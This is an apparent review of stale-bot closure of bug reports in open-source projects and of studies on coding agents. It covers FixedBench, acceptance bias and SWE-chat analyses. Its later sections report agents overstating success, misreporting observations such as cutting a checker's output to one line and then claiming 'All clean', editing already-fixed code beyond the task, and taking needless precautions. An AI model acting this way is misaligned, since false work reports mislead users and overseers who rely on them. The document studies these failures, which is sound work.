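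Some projects also lock closed issues, which prevents ordinary users from commenting on them. Locking is separate from closing on GitHub, and a maintainer or another bot can lock an issue after the stale bot has closed it. A reporter can still object in the thread of a closed issue, but once it is locked, she has to open a new report or reach the maintainers another way.

Silence on a report is occasionally weak evidence that the fault is gone. If a popular program crashed every time it started, other users would soon comment, and two quiet months would suggest that the crash had stopped. Most faults affect fewer people, who may find a workaround or never find the thread. In the calendar example, a maintainer had already seen the failure, and the later silence is no reason to think anyone changed the export code.

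### How projects set their timers

*Should I Stale or Should I Close?* (Wessel, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2019) examined the settings files of 765 open-source projects that used the Stale app. Of these, 671 applied it to both issues and pull requests, 75 only to issues, and 19 only to pull requests.

According to the paper's abstract, issues tagged as bug reports are exempt. This is true of most projects that had separate settings for issues, but not of the much larger group that used the same rules for issues and pull requests.

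| | Separate settings for issues | Shared settings |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 157 | 589 |
| Median days before the warning | 30 | 60 |
| Median days from warning to closure | 7 | 7 |
| Projects exempting bug reports | 67.6% | 17.6% |
| Projects using "wontfix" as the stale label | 15.9% | 41.5% |

Across both groups, only 210 of 746 projects (28%) exempted issues with a bug label. In the rest, a confirmed bug could close just like an abandoned question, unless it had another exempt label. The exemption also doesn't protect a bug report that nobody has labelled.

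The app's default label was "wontfix", and 270 of the 746 projects (36%) used it for inactive issues. Wessel and colleagues suggest that other projects changed the label because they already used "wontfix" for real decisions. By default, GitHub's newer tool, *Close Stale Issues and PRs*, labels inactive issues "Stale" and closes them with the reason "not_planned". Anyone who collects issues marked "wontfix" or "not_planned" will therefore probably include some that were closed automatically for inactivity. The C# sample may contain a few, although inactivity was not among the 26 reasons that Panichella and colleagues found.

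About 59% of the projects never changed the bot's settings file after adding it, and 49 projects kept every default. Eight projects set the first period to more than 36,000 days, or nearly a century, apparently because they misunderstood how the bot worked. By contrast, the maintainers of SaltStack, a project for managing servers, shortened the period in 59 small steps between May and December 2017 so that they would not have to inspect many newly stale issues at once. By December 2018 the bot had closed more than 3,500 issues there.

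### The dispute over closing inactive reports

Maintainers who use stale bots usually say they have more reports than they can read. When the developer Jeff Geerling wrote *Enabling a stale issue bot on my GitHub repositories* (2020), he had more than 1,500 open issues across 194 repositories, which he worked on in his spare time. At first he went through every list monthly, then quarterly, and eventually only once or twice a year for his better-known projects. Many reporters never came back, even when he had spent half an hour on a reply. He said he closed issues for lack of time, not because he thought they had no value, and that he could review them only when something serious had broken.

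The team behind Bazel, Google's tool for building software, gave a similar reason for a more cautious scheme that it began in late 2022. Its bot started with issues and pull requests more than three years old and closed them 14 days after a warning. The team planned to move on to newer ones until the limit reached six months. It exempted anything that had one of the two highest priorities, had not been triaged, or was waiting for a member of the team. The last exemption would have protected the calendar report while it kept that label, but a confirmed bug of ordinary priority could still be closed without it. The team acknowledged that some issues had languished because of its limited resources and that it might have closed some that were still relevant. It invited people to ask for these to be reopened.

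Critics object to the effect of closure on the issue record. In *GitHub stale bot considered harmful*, DeVault (2021) argued that maintainers have no duty to answer every issue and so need not be ashamed of a long list. He saw an open issue as a place where users can narrow down a problem, share workarounds and perhaps prepare a fix, even if this takes years. He disclosed that he worked for a competitor of GitHub, and recommended that that company's users first discuss problems on a mailing list and file a ticket only after somebody has confirmed the bug.

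A user of the web framework Ruby on Rails made a more specific complaint in a forum post, *GitHub issues being closed as "stale" after a period of inactivity*. Rails closed issues after three months without activity, even when a second person had reproduced the bug. The user always supplied a small example that showed the failure, and resented having to return every three months to confirm that the bug was still there. They accepted that the Rails team had too much to do, but wanted the number of open issues to show it. They also predicted duplicate reports, because people would not find the old report among the open ones.

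The prediction is plausible, since GitHub's issue list shows only open issues unless the user changes the filter. But DeVault and the Rails user didn't count duplicates, and Geerling and Bazel didn't count how many of the reports they closed described faults that still existed. To find out, someone would have to test a sample of the reports closed as stale against current versions.

Geerling and DeVault reach different conclusions, but both think that a volunteer may leave a report unanswered. Geerling wants the list of open issues to show what he might work on, while DeVault wants the list to show what users have found. A project can serve both purposes by labelling inactive issues without closing them, so that maintainers can filter them out. Wessel and colleagues found that 77 of the 765 projects they studied had switched off automatic closing.

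### What happened after 20 projects adopted the bot

The most detailed study of a stale bot's effects concerns pull requests, not bug reports. In *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development*, Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2023) compared 20 large open-source projects in the year before and the year after they adopted the bot. For each measure, they fitted a trend to the year before adoption, extended it as if the projects had not adopted the bot, and compared it with their model's estimates for the year after.

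In the first month, projects closed 15% more pull requests without merging them than expected from the earlier trend, as the bot cleared old ones. By the end of the year, they had closed 10% fewer and merged 24% fewer overall. Closed pull requests took 22% less time to resolve in the last month of that year, as expected when a timer closes them. Merged pull requests got their first review 21% sooner. The number of monthly contributors was 14% below the trend.

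The fall in contributors fits the critics' warnings about frustration, but Khatoonabadi and colleagues do not claim that the bot caused it. The comparison assumes that contributions and merges, which had been growing before adoption, would have kept growing at the same rate. A project whose growth was about to slow anyway would show the same shortfall. Khatoonabadi and colleagues argue that other changes are unlikely to have happened in most of the 20 projects in the same month, which makes an unrelated cause less likely but doesn't rule out a gradual one.

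Their data also show that in all 20 projects, the pull requests the bot warned about or closed tended to come from people who had submitted fewer before. In 19 projects these pull requests had waited longer between responses, and in 13 they had waited longer for a first response. Some of this waiting is expected, because the bot acts only on inactive pull requests. But in 14 projects they had also received more changes after submission than the others, so many of them were not careless contributions that their authors had abandoned at once.

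Across the 20 projects, the bot's activity depended mostly on how short a timer the maintainers chose, and backlog size did not explain how heavily projects relied on it. The blockchain project Solana had 27 open pull requests when it adopted the bot, which then closed about 30% of the open ones in an average month. The package collection Nixpkgs had 2,054, and its maintainers set the bot to label inactive ones after 180 days and never close them. This weakens the argument that a large backlog forces maintainers to use automatic closure, at least for pull requests in large projects. It doesn't address Geerling's case, since he was looking after 194 repositories in his spare time.

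### Reports that stay open but go unread

Leaving reports open does not ensure that anyone reads them. *Bug-monitoring expectations and Fedora GNOME packages* (Brockmeier, 2026), written for the Linux news site LWN, described a dispute about this. Fedora is a Linux distribution that packages software from other projects, called upstream projects, and delivers it to users as one system. One upstream project is GNOME, which produces Fedora's main desktop. Since November 2023, people who reported bugs in many of Fedora's GNOME packages had received an automatic reply saying that the reports were "not actively monitored" and suggesting that they report the problem to GNOME.

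In 2020 the developer Michael Catanzaro looked up five other maintainers of GNOME packages and found between 182 and 511 bugs assigned to each. He wrote that serious reports were going unanswered and that this was unfair to users. Another maintainer, Owen Taylor, admitted to ignoring hundreds of reports. He said that clearing them would have been close to a full-time job, although they contained interesting material and sometimes led to fixes upstream.

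But Fedora's policy requires maintainers to deal with bugs in a timely manner. In February 2026 Carl George asked the Fedora Engineering Steering Committee to resolve the conflict and argued that either the policy or the message had to change. Neal Gompa pointed out that the team for KDE, a rival desktop, also had a very heavy workload and had not asked for special treatment. He thought that maintainers who pass nothing on add little value for users or upstream developers.

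Users whom Fedora sends upstream may find that GNOME won't accept their reports either. Fabio Valentini, a member of the committee, had seen GNOME changes break another desktop that Fedora ships, and GNOME's developers had told him that the changes were features, not bugs. Catanzaro replied that it was unrealistic to expect packagers to read reports filed with Fedora. He proposed that, once Fedora had moved to a new tracker, a form would direct users to GNOME before they filed anything.

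On 28 April the committee agreed to remove the sentence about monitoring from the automatic reply, and the change took effect the next day. The reply still included the advice to contact GNOME, but no longer included the warning that Fedora's maintainers might never read users' reports. The committee gave no guidance on whether maintainers may ignore reports, and planned to discuss the matter again with Catanzaro and a colleague.

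## Whether agents reproduce a bug before they change the code

Coding agents often edit the code before checking that the reported bug is there. In the most direct test, agents changed working code in 35 to 65% of runs on bugs that no longer existed. They also made the opposite mistake, usually leaving broken code alone when an earlier patch had failed to fix it.

### How FixedBench works

Both results come from FixedBench, which Gloaguen and colleagues built from 200 randomly chosen tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In a normal SWE-bench task, the agent receives a bug report and the code from before the fix. In FixedBench, it receives the same report, but the code already contains the maintainers' fix. The correct response is to leave the program unchanged, though the agent may add tests or documentation.

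Maintainers often receive reports of bugs that have already been fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues cite earlier research that found up to 49% of bug reports were duplicates, and a duplicate can stay open after someone fixes the original bug. Bugs that another change had already fixed were also the largest group among the WORKSFORME reports that researchers have sorted by cause.

The standard condition makes the right answer easy to find. The software is ready to run, and the latest commit (a recorded change in the project's history) is the fix. In a harder condition, the researchers deleted the history and left the agent to install what it needed.

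An agent counts as abstaining if nothing remains of its patch after all changes to tests, documentation and comments are removed. On fully fixed code, any remaining edit counts as a failure, whether it breaks the program or adds a harmless extra check.

The five models were Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B, each in its developer's own harness. The researchers also ran GPT-5.3 Codex in an open-source harness called Sorcar. They compared four prompts:

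- **Report only.** The agent receives the bug report and nothing else from the user.
- **Edit.** A sentence before the report asks the agent to edit the code to address it.
- **Reproduce.** The agent should first reproduce the issue, then fix it and check the result.
- **Abstain or fix.** The agent should first reproduce the issue. If it is not present, the agent should say so and make no changes, and otherwise fix it.

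To save money, they ran the full set of prompts and conditions only on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini.

### How often agents edited working code

With only the bug report, none of the five models abstained in more than 67% of the tasks. Even the best ones therefore made a needless edit in about one task in three. The prompt made a large difference:

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6: tried to reproduce before editing | Sonnet 4.6: abstained | GPT-5.4 mini: abstained |
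|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 42.5% | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | – | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce | 70.0% | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Abstain or fix | 81.5% | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The abstention rates have margins of error of four to seven percentage points. The gain from the last prompt is well beyond that for GPT-5.4 mini and is unlikely to be chance for Sonnet 4.6 (p ≈ 0.01). GPT-5.3 Codex improved by a similar amount in the Sorcar harness, from 57.6% to 83.5%. Permission to abstain did not lower repair rates on the original versions of the tasks, which still contained the bugs. Sonnet 4.6 repaired 72.0% with the report alone and 72.5% with the abstain-or-fix prompt, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 60.8% to 65.5%.

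Agents relied partly on visible signs that someone had fixed the bug. Without the project's history and a ready environment, abstention under the report-only prompt fell to 50.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Adding a passing test for the exact issue to the project raised abstention to 72.7% and 70.0%, but agents still made needless edits in more than a quarter of runs.

GPT-5.4 mini's correct abstention rate rose from 61.5% at the lowest of four reasoning effort settings to 65.8% at the highest, but the difference was not significant. The main experiment also used the highest setting and got 60.5%. These two measurements of apparently the same setup differed by 5.3 percentage points, more than the 4.3-point difference between the lowest and highest settings.

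FixedBench does not show how much damage these edits would do, but *Termination Lag* (2026) gives some idea. It studied agents that keep working after they have found a correct patch, and 1% to 8% of the runs that reached one ended with an incorrect patch, depending on the setup. Those agents were changing their own work and spent much of the extra time on checks, so the figures may not apply to needless edits of someone else's fix. But they suggest that most edits to correct code leave it working, and that the bigger problem is often the extra code that maintainers have to review and keep.

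### Why an attempt at reproduction was not enough

The reproduce prompt raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of early reproduction attempts from 42.5% to 70.0% but left its abstention rate almost unchanged. To find out why, Gloaguen and colleagues defined ten kinds of behaviour from 50 records of its runs and used GPT-5.4 to check all the runs for them. The bug can't occur in fully fixed code, so they counted an attempt to trigger the failure as reproduction.

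Among runs with the report alone, agents tried to reproduce the bug before any edit in 49.2% of those that ended in abstention and 30.0% of those that ended in a needless edit. That works out to 85 agents that tried to reproduce the bug first, of which 64 (75%) abstained, and 115 that didn't, of which 66 (57%) abstained. Abstention was more strongly associated with looking at the project's history. Of the 105 agents that did so, 79% abstained, compared with 49% of the other 95.

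These comparisons don't show that checking caused the agents to abstain, since some tasks may have made both more likely. The reproduce prompt is better evidence because the researchers varied the prompt themselves. It led more agents to acknowledge that the bug was already fixed (79.5%, up from 68.0%). However, about 159 agents acknowledged the fix and only 131 abstained, so at least 28 acknowledged it and still changed the code. With the abstain-or-fix prompt, the gap almost disappeared, as 81.0% acknowledged the fix and 80.5% abstained.

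Gloaguen and colleagues attribute these edits to action bias, and conclude that agents abstain when the prompt presents making no change as a success. The data fit this explanation, but the reproduce prompt also told the agent to fix the issue, so it didn't test the effect of reproduction alone. GPT-5.4 mini abstained in 47.5% of tasks with that prompt, compared with 36.5% with the edit prompt and 60.5% with the report alone. Perhaps reproduction made the model more cautious, but the instruction to fix the issue outweighed that effect. A prompt that asked only for reproduction would separate the two effects.

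The behaviour counts are also approximate. In 50 hand-labelled runs, GPT-5.4 found 75% of the behaviours that were present, and about 80% of the behaviours it reported were correct. Its misses and false reports roughly cancelled out in the totals, though not necessarily for each behaviour.

In 87.1% of the runs that ended in a needless edit, the agent repaired a similar issue instead of the reported one, and in 47.1% it made a change that did not affect the program's behavior. Some runs included both. The researchers did not check whether the similar issues were real faults, so some may have been. A maintainer might welcome such a repair but would not expect it in a patch for a bug that no longer exists.

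An earlier blog post by the same group at ETH Zurich described individual runs. In one, GPT-5.4 mini changed the code in the web framework Django that opens a PostgreSQL database before running the relevant test. When the prompt allowed it to make no change, it tried to reproduce the bug first and left the code alone. In another run, GLM-5 found that an earlier commit had already fixed the reported issue, then changed unrelated code to fix a bug that did not exist.

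The post used a different sample of 235 tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini abstained much less often there: 24% with the report alone, 30% with an instruction to reproduce, and 77% with explicit permission to abstain. Permission had a large effect in both samples. The instruction to reproduce helped slightly in this sample but did harm in the later one, so it is safer to conclude that it doesn't help much than that it backfires. The post also found that abstention had little to do with a model's SWE-bench score and was more closely related to how readily the model objected to nonsensical requests in another benchmark.

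### When the earlier fix is wrong

An agent that never changes the code would get a perfect score on code that is already fully fixed. To test whether agents could tell a good fix from a bad one, Gloaguen and colleagues prepared 150 tasks with a faulty fix. They had a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, attempt each repair and kept the patches that failed the tests. They then gave the patched code and the original bug report to Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. The bug still needed work, so leaving the code unchanged was the wrong response.

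| | Sonnet 4.6, report only | Sonnet 4.6, abstain or fix | GPT-5.4 mini, report only | GPT-5.4 mini, abstain or fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left fully fixed code alone (right) | 65.0% | 80.5% | 60.5% | 88.5% |
| Left partly fixed code alone (wrong) | 70.7% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 93.6% |
| Repaired the partly fixed code | 8.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% |

In every column, the agents left broken code unchanged at least as often as working code. The prompt that prevented needless edits also made them leave broken code unchanged more often. Agents that could tell the two cases apart would have left working code unchanged much more often than broken code.

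The rows aren't directly comparable, however, because selecting bugs that the weaker model had failed to fix favored harder ones. Even without a faulty patch in place, Sonnet 4.6 repaired only 27.3% of these bugs and GPT-5.4 mini 24.4%, far below their usual rates. A bug that is hard to repair may also be hard to trigger. Some patches may also have done what the bug report asked but failed a test of something the report didn't mention, in which case abstaining was more reasonable than the score suggests.

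*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents in general, addresses the problem of unequal tasks by pairing each task that requires action with a version that requires none. One of its scores measures restraint only on pairs where the agent completed the version requiring action. A similar score for FixedBench would show whether agents abstain because they have recognised a good fix or because they can't find the fault.

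The faulty patch seems to have reduced repairs mainly by stopping agents from editing the code. Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in 29.3% of the partly fixed tasks and repaired 8.7%, so about 30% of its attempts succeeded, close to its 27.3% success rate on the same bugs without the patch. For GPT-5.4 mini, the corresponding rates were 23% with the patch and 24% without it. The comparison is rough because the agents may have attempted the easier bugs.

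Allowing agents to abstain led to few lost repairs. For Sonnet 4.6, the abstain-or-fix prompt avoided about 16 needless edits per 100 fully fixed bugs and lost about three repairs per 100 partly fixed ones, a loss too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the additional abstentions replaced repair attempts that would have failed anyway. Maintainers who care only about the code would probably benefit from this prompt. But the prompt also instructs the agent to report that the issue is absent, and on partly fixed code that report would be false. The researchers did not count these false reports.

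### The comparison with "works for me"

A maintainer who receives a stale report and sees no failure typically writes "works for me" and changes nothing. In at least a third of such cases, the agents in FixedBench changed a program that already worked. A general habit of dismissing bug reports, whether learned from issue trackers or elsewhere, does not easily explain these changes.

The agents' behaviour on partly fixed code looks more like the tracker closures. An agent that saw a plausible patch in the right function may have assumed that it worked, like a developer who guesses that another patch has fixed the bug. Or it may have tried to reproduce the bug with an example that the faulty patch happened to handle, like the triager who tested in the wrong time zone. Gloaguen and colleagues published behaviour counts only for the fully fixed tasks, so it isn't clear which happened more often.

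For the Berlin report, suppose the last commit is titled "Handle clock changes in CSV export" but handles only the spring change. An agent might read the title, export an event in March, see the row and stop. Without that commit, the agent would be more likely to look for code to change.

### Whether the instructions are to blame

In *Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are* (2026), the software developer Doug Seven objected to how people had interpreted the ETH Zurich post. He argued that a request to fix a bug implies that there is one, and that a junior engineer given the same request might also change something rather than return without a fix. Since GPT-5.4 mini went from 24% to 77% when the prompt allowed abstention, he concluded that the model already had the ability and that the researchers had overemphasized training. He recommended asking agents to evaluate an issue and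 decide whether it warrants a change.

Seven is right that the prompt matters a great deal, and the later paper supports this, since needless edits were more common when the prompt explicitly asked for an edit. But the default prompt in that paper contained only the bug report, with no request for a fix, and agents still edited the code in at least a third of the tasks. The general instructions in each harness, which the researchers did not vary, may have been partly responsible. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect the training instead.

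The partly fixed tasks are a bigger problem for Seven's argument, because with the better prompt agents left both fixed and broken code alone more often. If the prompt had revealed an ability to recognise working code, they should have left broken code alone less often. The ETH Zurich post had already reported a smaller version of this test, in which Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini left faulty patches unrepaired in 70% and 94% of cases when the prompt allowed it. Seven did not discuss that result. The prompt made agents less ready to edit, which is useful when most reports are stale, but these data don't suggest that it made them better at judging the code.

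### Newer models

The models tested in FixedBench date from early 2026 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published FixedBench results for their successors. Later studies of related tasks suggest that both errors persist.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) offers the closest test of needless edits, in which a user wrongly complains about working code. Standard agents changed source files after 56 to 80% of these complaints, depending on the model. In the paper's method, the agent records what it has tested before it replies, and can then ask the user for a concrete failing case instead of rewriting code that passes. This reduced the share to between 23% and 50%. A careful triager treats a vague report in a similar way. The method relies on the record of earlier tests as well as on permission to do nothing.

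Agents also take unnecessary precautions in tasks that do need a change. In *ParanoiaEval*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of tasks that differed in a single fact. In one version, the code or the instructions showed that a precaution was pointless, for example because another system already ran the tests. Agents still took unnecessary precautions in 11.2 to 58.7% of these runs, and the models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at avoiding them. Luo and colleagues relate this to the action bias in FixedBench, since in both cases an agent keeps acting after evidence shows the action is unnecessary. However, making extra backups and checks differs from repairing a bug that isn't there.

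The tendency to accept a faulty fix has stronger support. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task complete although its work failed hidden tests. They then gave a second agent the original request and the unfinished result, without mentioning that the first attempt had failed. Each agent also tried the same tasks from the beginning, so the comparison doesn't suffer from the unequal tasks in FixedBench. These are the results for the part of the study based on code repositories:

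| Agent | Success from the original code | Success from the faulty earlier work | Failed runs from the faulty work that ended with the same tests failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 58.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 78.9% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% |

Every agent did worse when most of the work seemed to be finished. The typical inherited version of the code already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. When the agents started from the original code, they passed between 73% and 88% of the tests that the earlier work had failed, but they passed only between 14% and 48% of them when they inherited that work.

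The second agents looked at the changes they inherited but mostly kept them and worked within the same files. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected the earlier work, ran the project's own tests, which all passed, and submitted without changing any files. It failed 11 hidden tests that it had passed when it started from the original code. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, because the agent decides what remains to be done based on the earlier work instead of comparing that work with the request.

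GPT-6-Sol identified the fault in the earlier work and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 sampled failed runs, whereas three of the other agents each did so in at most 2 of 30. Its success rate still fell to about half its usual level. Many of these tasks require large pieces of new work, so the results may not fully apply to short bug reports.

A user's own edits can have a similar effect. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests agents while a user changes the code. MiniMax M2.7, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often kept user edits that conflicted with the task, which accounted for more than 70% of the failures the researchers examined for these models.

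One reason may be that even strong models are poor judges of finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, whether an implementation was correct, without revealing who had written it. The models were right 53% of the time, slightly better than guessing. If an agent can't tell working code from broken code, a prompt can mainly change how often it edits, as happened in FixedBench. Outside information helps more. In the same paper, agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when told that their work had failed verification, and between a quarter and a half when they were also told which test had failed.

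Agents make the same two errors when they write documentation. In *DoGBench* (2026), they sometimes described internal changes that no user would notice, often because a name in the code sounded relevant. They also skipped changes that users needed to know about, for example because no existing page covered the feature. In both cases, they relied on a superficial sign instead of working out what a user would experience.

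### Reproduction and success on real bugs

FixedBench shows what agents do when there is nothing to repair. When a bug is still present, reproducing it should help an agent find the cause and test its repair. Agents have tried this since the early systems. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an agent of the same name, listed reproducing an issue among the agent's common patterns of action.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) is the largest study of how such habits relate to success. It analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and classified each step by fixed rules. For example, a script whose name began with "reproduce_" counted as a reproduction script. The study compared successful and failed runs on the same task so that easy tasks would not distort the result. Agents that gathered more context before editing and spent more of their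 effort on validation succeeded more often.

The paper's example is a Django bug that made a number lose decimal places. Claude 4 Sonnet read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, ran several checks and solved the task. GPT-4 took almost the same number of steps in the same harness, but it introduced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and did not solve the task.

Neither the example nor the overall result shows that reproduction caused the success. Claude 4 Sonnet is a much stronger model than GPT-4, and Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the model largely determined both how an agent worked and whether it succeeded. A better model may reproduce more bugs and also write better repairs for other reasons. The study's validation category also includes ordinary test runs, so it doesn't show the effect of reproduction scripts alone. To isolate that effect, researchers could use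 the same model for every attempt and, in half of them, prevent it from running the program before its first edit.

A bug report that includes code to reproduce the bug doesn't guarantee a repair. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 12 bugs that none of the 19 agents repaired with 25 that all of them did. Both groups needed only small changes. Reports for eight of the 12 unrepaired bugs included code that reproduced the bug, compared with six of the 25 repaired ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção tested 90 features and would expect a few differences of this size by chance, so this result doesn't show that such code is harmful. They attribute the failures to a poor understanding of how the program's parts fit together.

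*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes similar cases from individual runs by SWE-agent, OpenHands and Prometheus. On one Django bug, SWE-agent and OpenHands both reproduced the bug but misjudged its cause and wrote complicated fixes that failed. Prometheus solved it with a small change that followed the project's existing style. On a bug in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, SWE-agent reproduced the failure and then wrote a patch that made the program ignore every file. Prometheus couldn't reproduce that bug but correctly identified its cause by reading the code, although it reached a limit before writing a patch. Majgaonkar and colleagues selected these cases because only one of the three agents had succeeded, so the cases can't show how often reproduction helps.

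Reproduction can also fail without the agent noticing. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tracked 14 agents through each stage of searching for bugs in interactive software. They reached the feature that contained the bug in 75.4% of runs but identified the faulty behaviour in only 50.0%. In a test with an online shop, for example, Grok 4.6 repaired several things on the account page but never tried the photo upload, where the bug was. Other agents triggered a failure and did not recognise it.

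A clear bug report would make the search easier because it tells the agent where to look and what to expect. With a vague report, an agent may do no better than agents did in this benchmark. An agent that opens the right page and sees nothing wrong should therefore say what it tried and leave the report open.

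## What agents claim when they say a bug is fixed

Many users read an agent's work report without looking at its commands or code. In the best sample of such reports from ordinary use, 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. When agents backed down after users challenged them, the agents had usually overstated how much they had achieved. Nobody appears to have counted how often agents wrongly tell users that a bug is absent.

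### Claims that agents took back

Yang and colleagues, who described the case of the missing database tables, studied SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers had agreed to log. They started from 1,221 episodes that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept those in which a user disputed a claim about the agent's work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, which gave them 395 claims. For 56 of these, the records did not show clearly enough what had gone wrong. The researchers sorted the other 339 into four categories:

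| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after pushing a change to the wrong repository, so the user's pull request stayed as it was |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent cut a code checker's output down to one line about the number of files checked, then reported "All clean" |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent said that a program never prints its closing message in a trial run, and the user produced a trial run with that message |
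| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent called a new release healthy because of a check on the previous one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

In 110 claims in the largest category, the agent treated a job as complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, it promised behaviour under conditions the code didn't handle. For example, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect.

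In another 56 claims, the agent treated a real edit or a limited test as proof that something worked. In the database case, for example, the agent took its new setup calls as proof that the tables would exist. Another agent tested a plugin in isolation, with a stand-in for the program the plugin connects to. The plugin loaded in 19 milliseconds and the agent said it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

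Agents rarely invented work in these cases. Only 13 of the 339 claims were wrong about whether or when the agent had done something, or what that action had changed. Usually the agent had actually edited code and run tests, but claimed more than that work showed. A user who checks only that the edits and tests exist would miss most of these errors.

The 339 claims can't show how often agents make such errors, because the collection leaves out all accurate reports, false claims that no user noticed, and false claims that the agent went on defending. The shares in the table may also be skewed, because overstated success is probably easier to catch than a faulty explanation. A user soon finds out that a program still crashes, but may never discover that the agent's explanation of the crash was wrong. The true share of overstated success may therefore be lower than 69.3%.

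### How many reports contain such a claim

To estimate a rate, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one work report from each, whether or not the user had complained. They excluded sessions without a usable report and reports that were outside the study's scope or could not be classified, which left 435 reports. One author compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another checked the results. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what the records supported.

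Unfaithful claims appeared in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these reports, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

This sample can give a rate because it includes reports that nobody disputed. With 435 reports, chance alone could move the figure by four or five percentage points either way. Yang and colleagues warn that the figure describes only the reports they sampled, not all of SWE-chat. They took one report per session, so a report from a session with many reports was less likely to be selected. They also kept reports in the total when some claims in them could not be settled, which may have lowered the figure.

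Applying the 37% to other settings is riskier still. Developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their logs and are probably early adopters. Claude models also wrote about 95% of the responses with a named model in the part of SWE-chat that Tang and colleagues used, so the figure may be weak evidence about agents from other companies.

The 37% also does not measure how often agents claim a fix without verifying it. The sample covers all kinds of programming work, and Yang and colleagues did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test. If an agent edited the calendar program's export function and reported a fix without running anything, that alone would not make the claim unfaithful. The share of fix reports that lack a test before and after the change could therefore be higher than 37%.

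### What developers complain about

Tang and colleagues instead measured developers' complaints to their agents. They combined SWE-chat with a larger set of exported chat histories, which gave 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. They used GPT-5.4 to search each session for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed episodes that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

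Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes. It was the third most common problem, after breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). In one episode, the developer asked the agent to recheck, item by item, that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer's next message was an error about a missing database column.

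The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions or reports. It corresponds to about 3,600 episodes, or roughly 18 for every 100 sessions, and some sessions had more than one. Since a session can contain many work reports and 37% of the sampled reports had an unfaithful claim, developers probably did not complain about most such claims. The comparison is loose because the larger study also included older agents and many sessions inside code editors.

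Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. But complaints per developer message fell over the same period, so the growing share does not show that false reports became more common.

The rise is also not statistically significant when editor and command-line sessions are tested separately. Inaccurate self-reporting accounts for a larger share of complaints in command-line sessions (26.66%) than in editor sessions (20.36%), and command-line sessions became more common in the later months, so some of the rise may reflect that shift. Yang and colleagues cite the trend when they call unfaithful reporting a growing concern, but the data are too weak to show that agents now report their work less faithfully.

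### How much a report of success tells the user

Session logs rarely show whether an agent's work was correct, but a benchmark with hidden tests lets researchers compare what the agent reported with what it achieved. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models 69 long tasks, each divided into 5 to 15 steps. For example, an agent might build a database and then extend it release by release, always working on its own earlier code. Claude Opus 5.5 then classified 2,157 of the agents' final reports without knowing which model had written them or whether the step had passed.

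In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and named no shortcoming. In 26% it named a specific problem but stopped anyway, in 3% it blamed the time limit, and in 19% it gave no final report. Agents also reported completion without reservation in 73% of the steps they passed.

Because agents report success so often in both cases, the report carries little information. About 65% of all steps failed, and among steps with an unreserved report of completion, 57% still failed. The benefit of reading the report varied between models:

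| Model | Steps that failed | Steps that failed after an unreserved report of completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

The two Claude models named problems in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%. A Claude model classified the reports without being told which model had written each one, but it might still have favoured reports written in a familiar style.

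An agent can fail a step and still describe its work accurately. A step counts as failed if the code misses a single hidden check, and some steps require the agent to make a function faster than a reference version. In 88% of the speed-related failures, the output was correct but the code was too slow. For unreserved reports, the 52% is therefore an upper limit on how often agents claimed a success they had not achieved.

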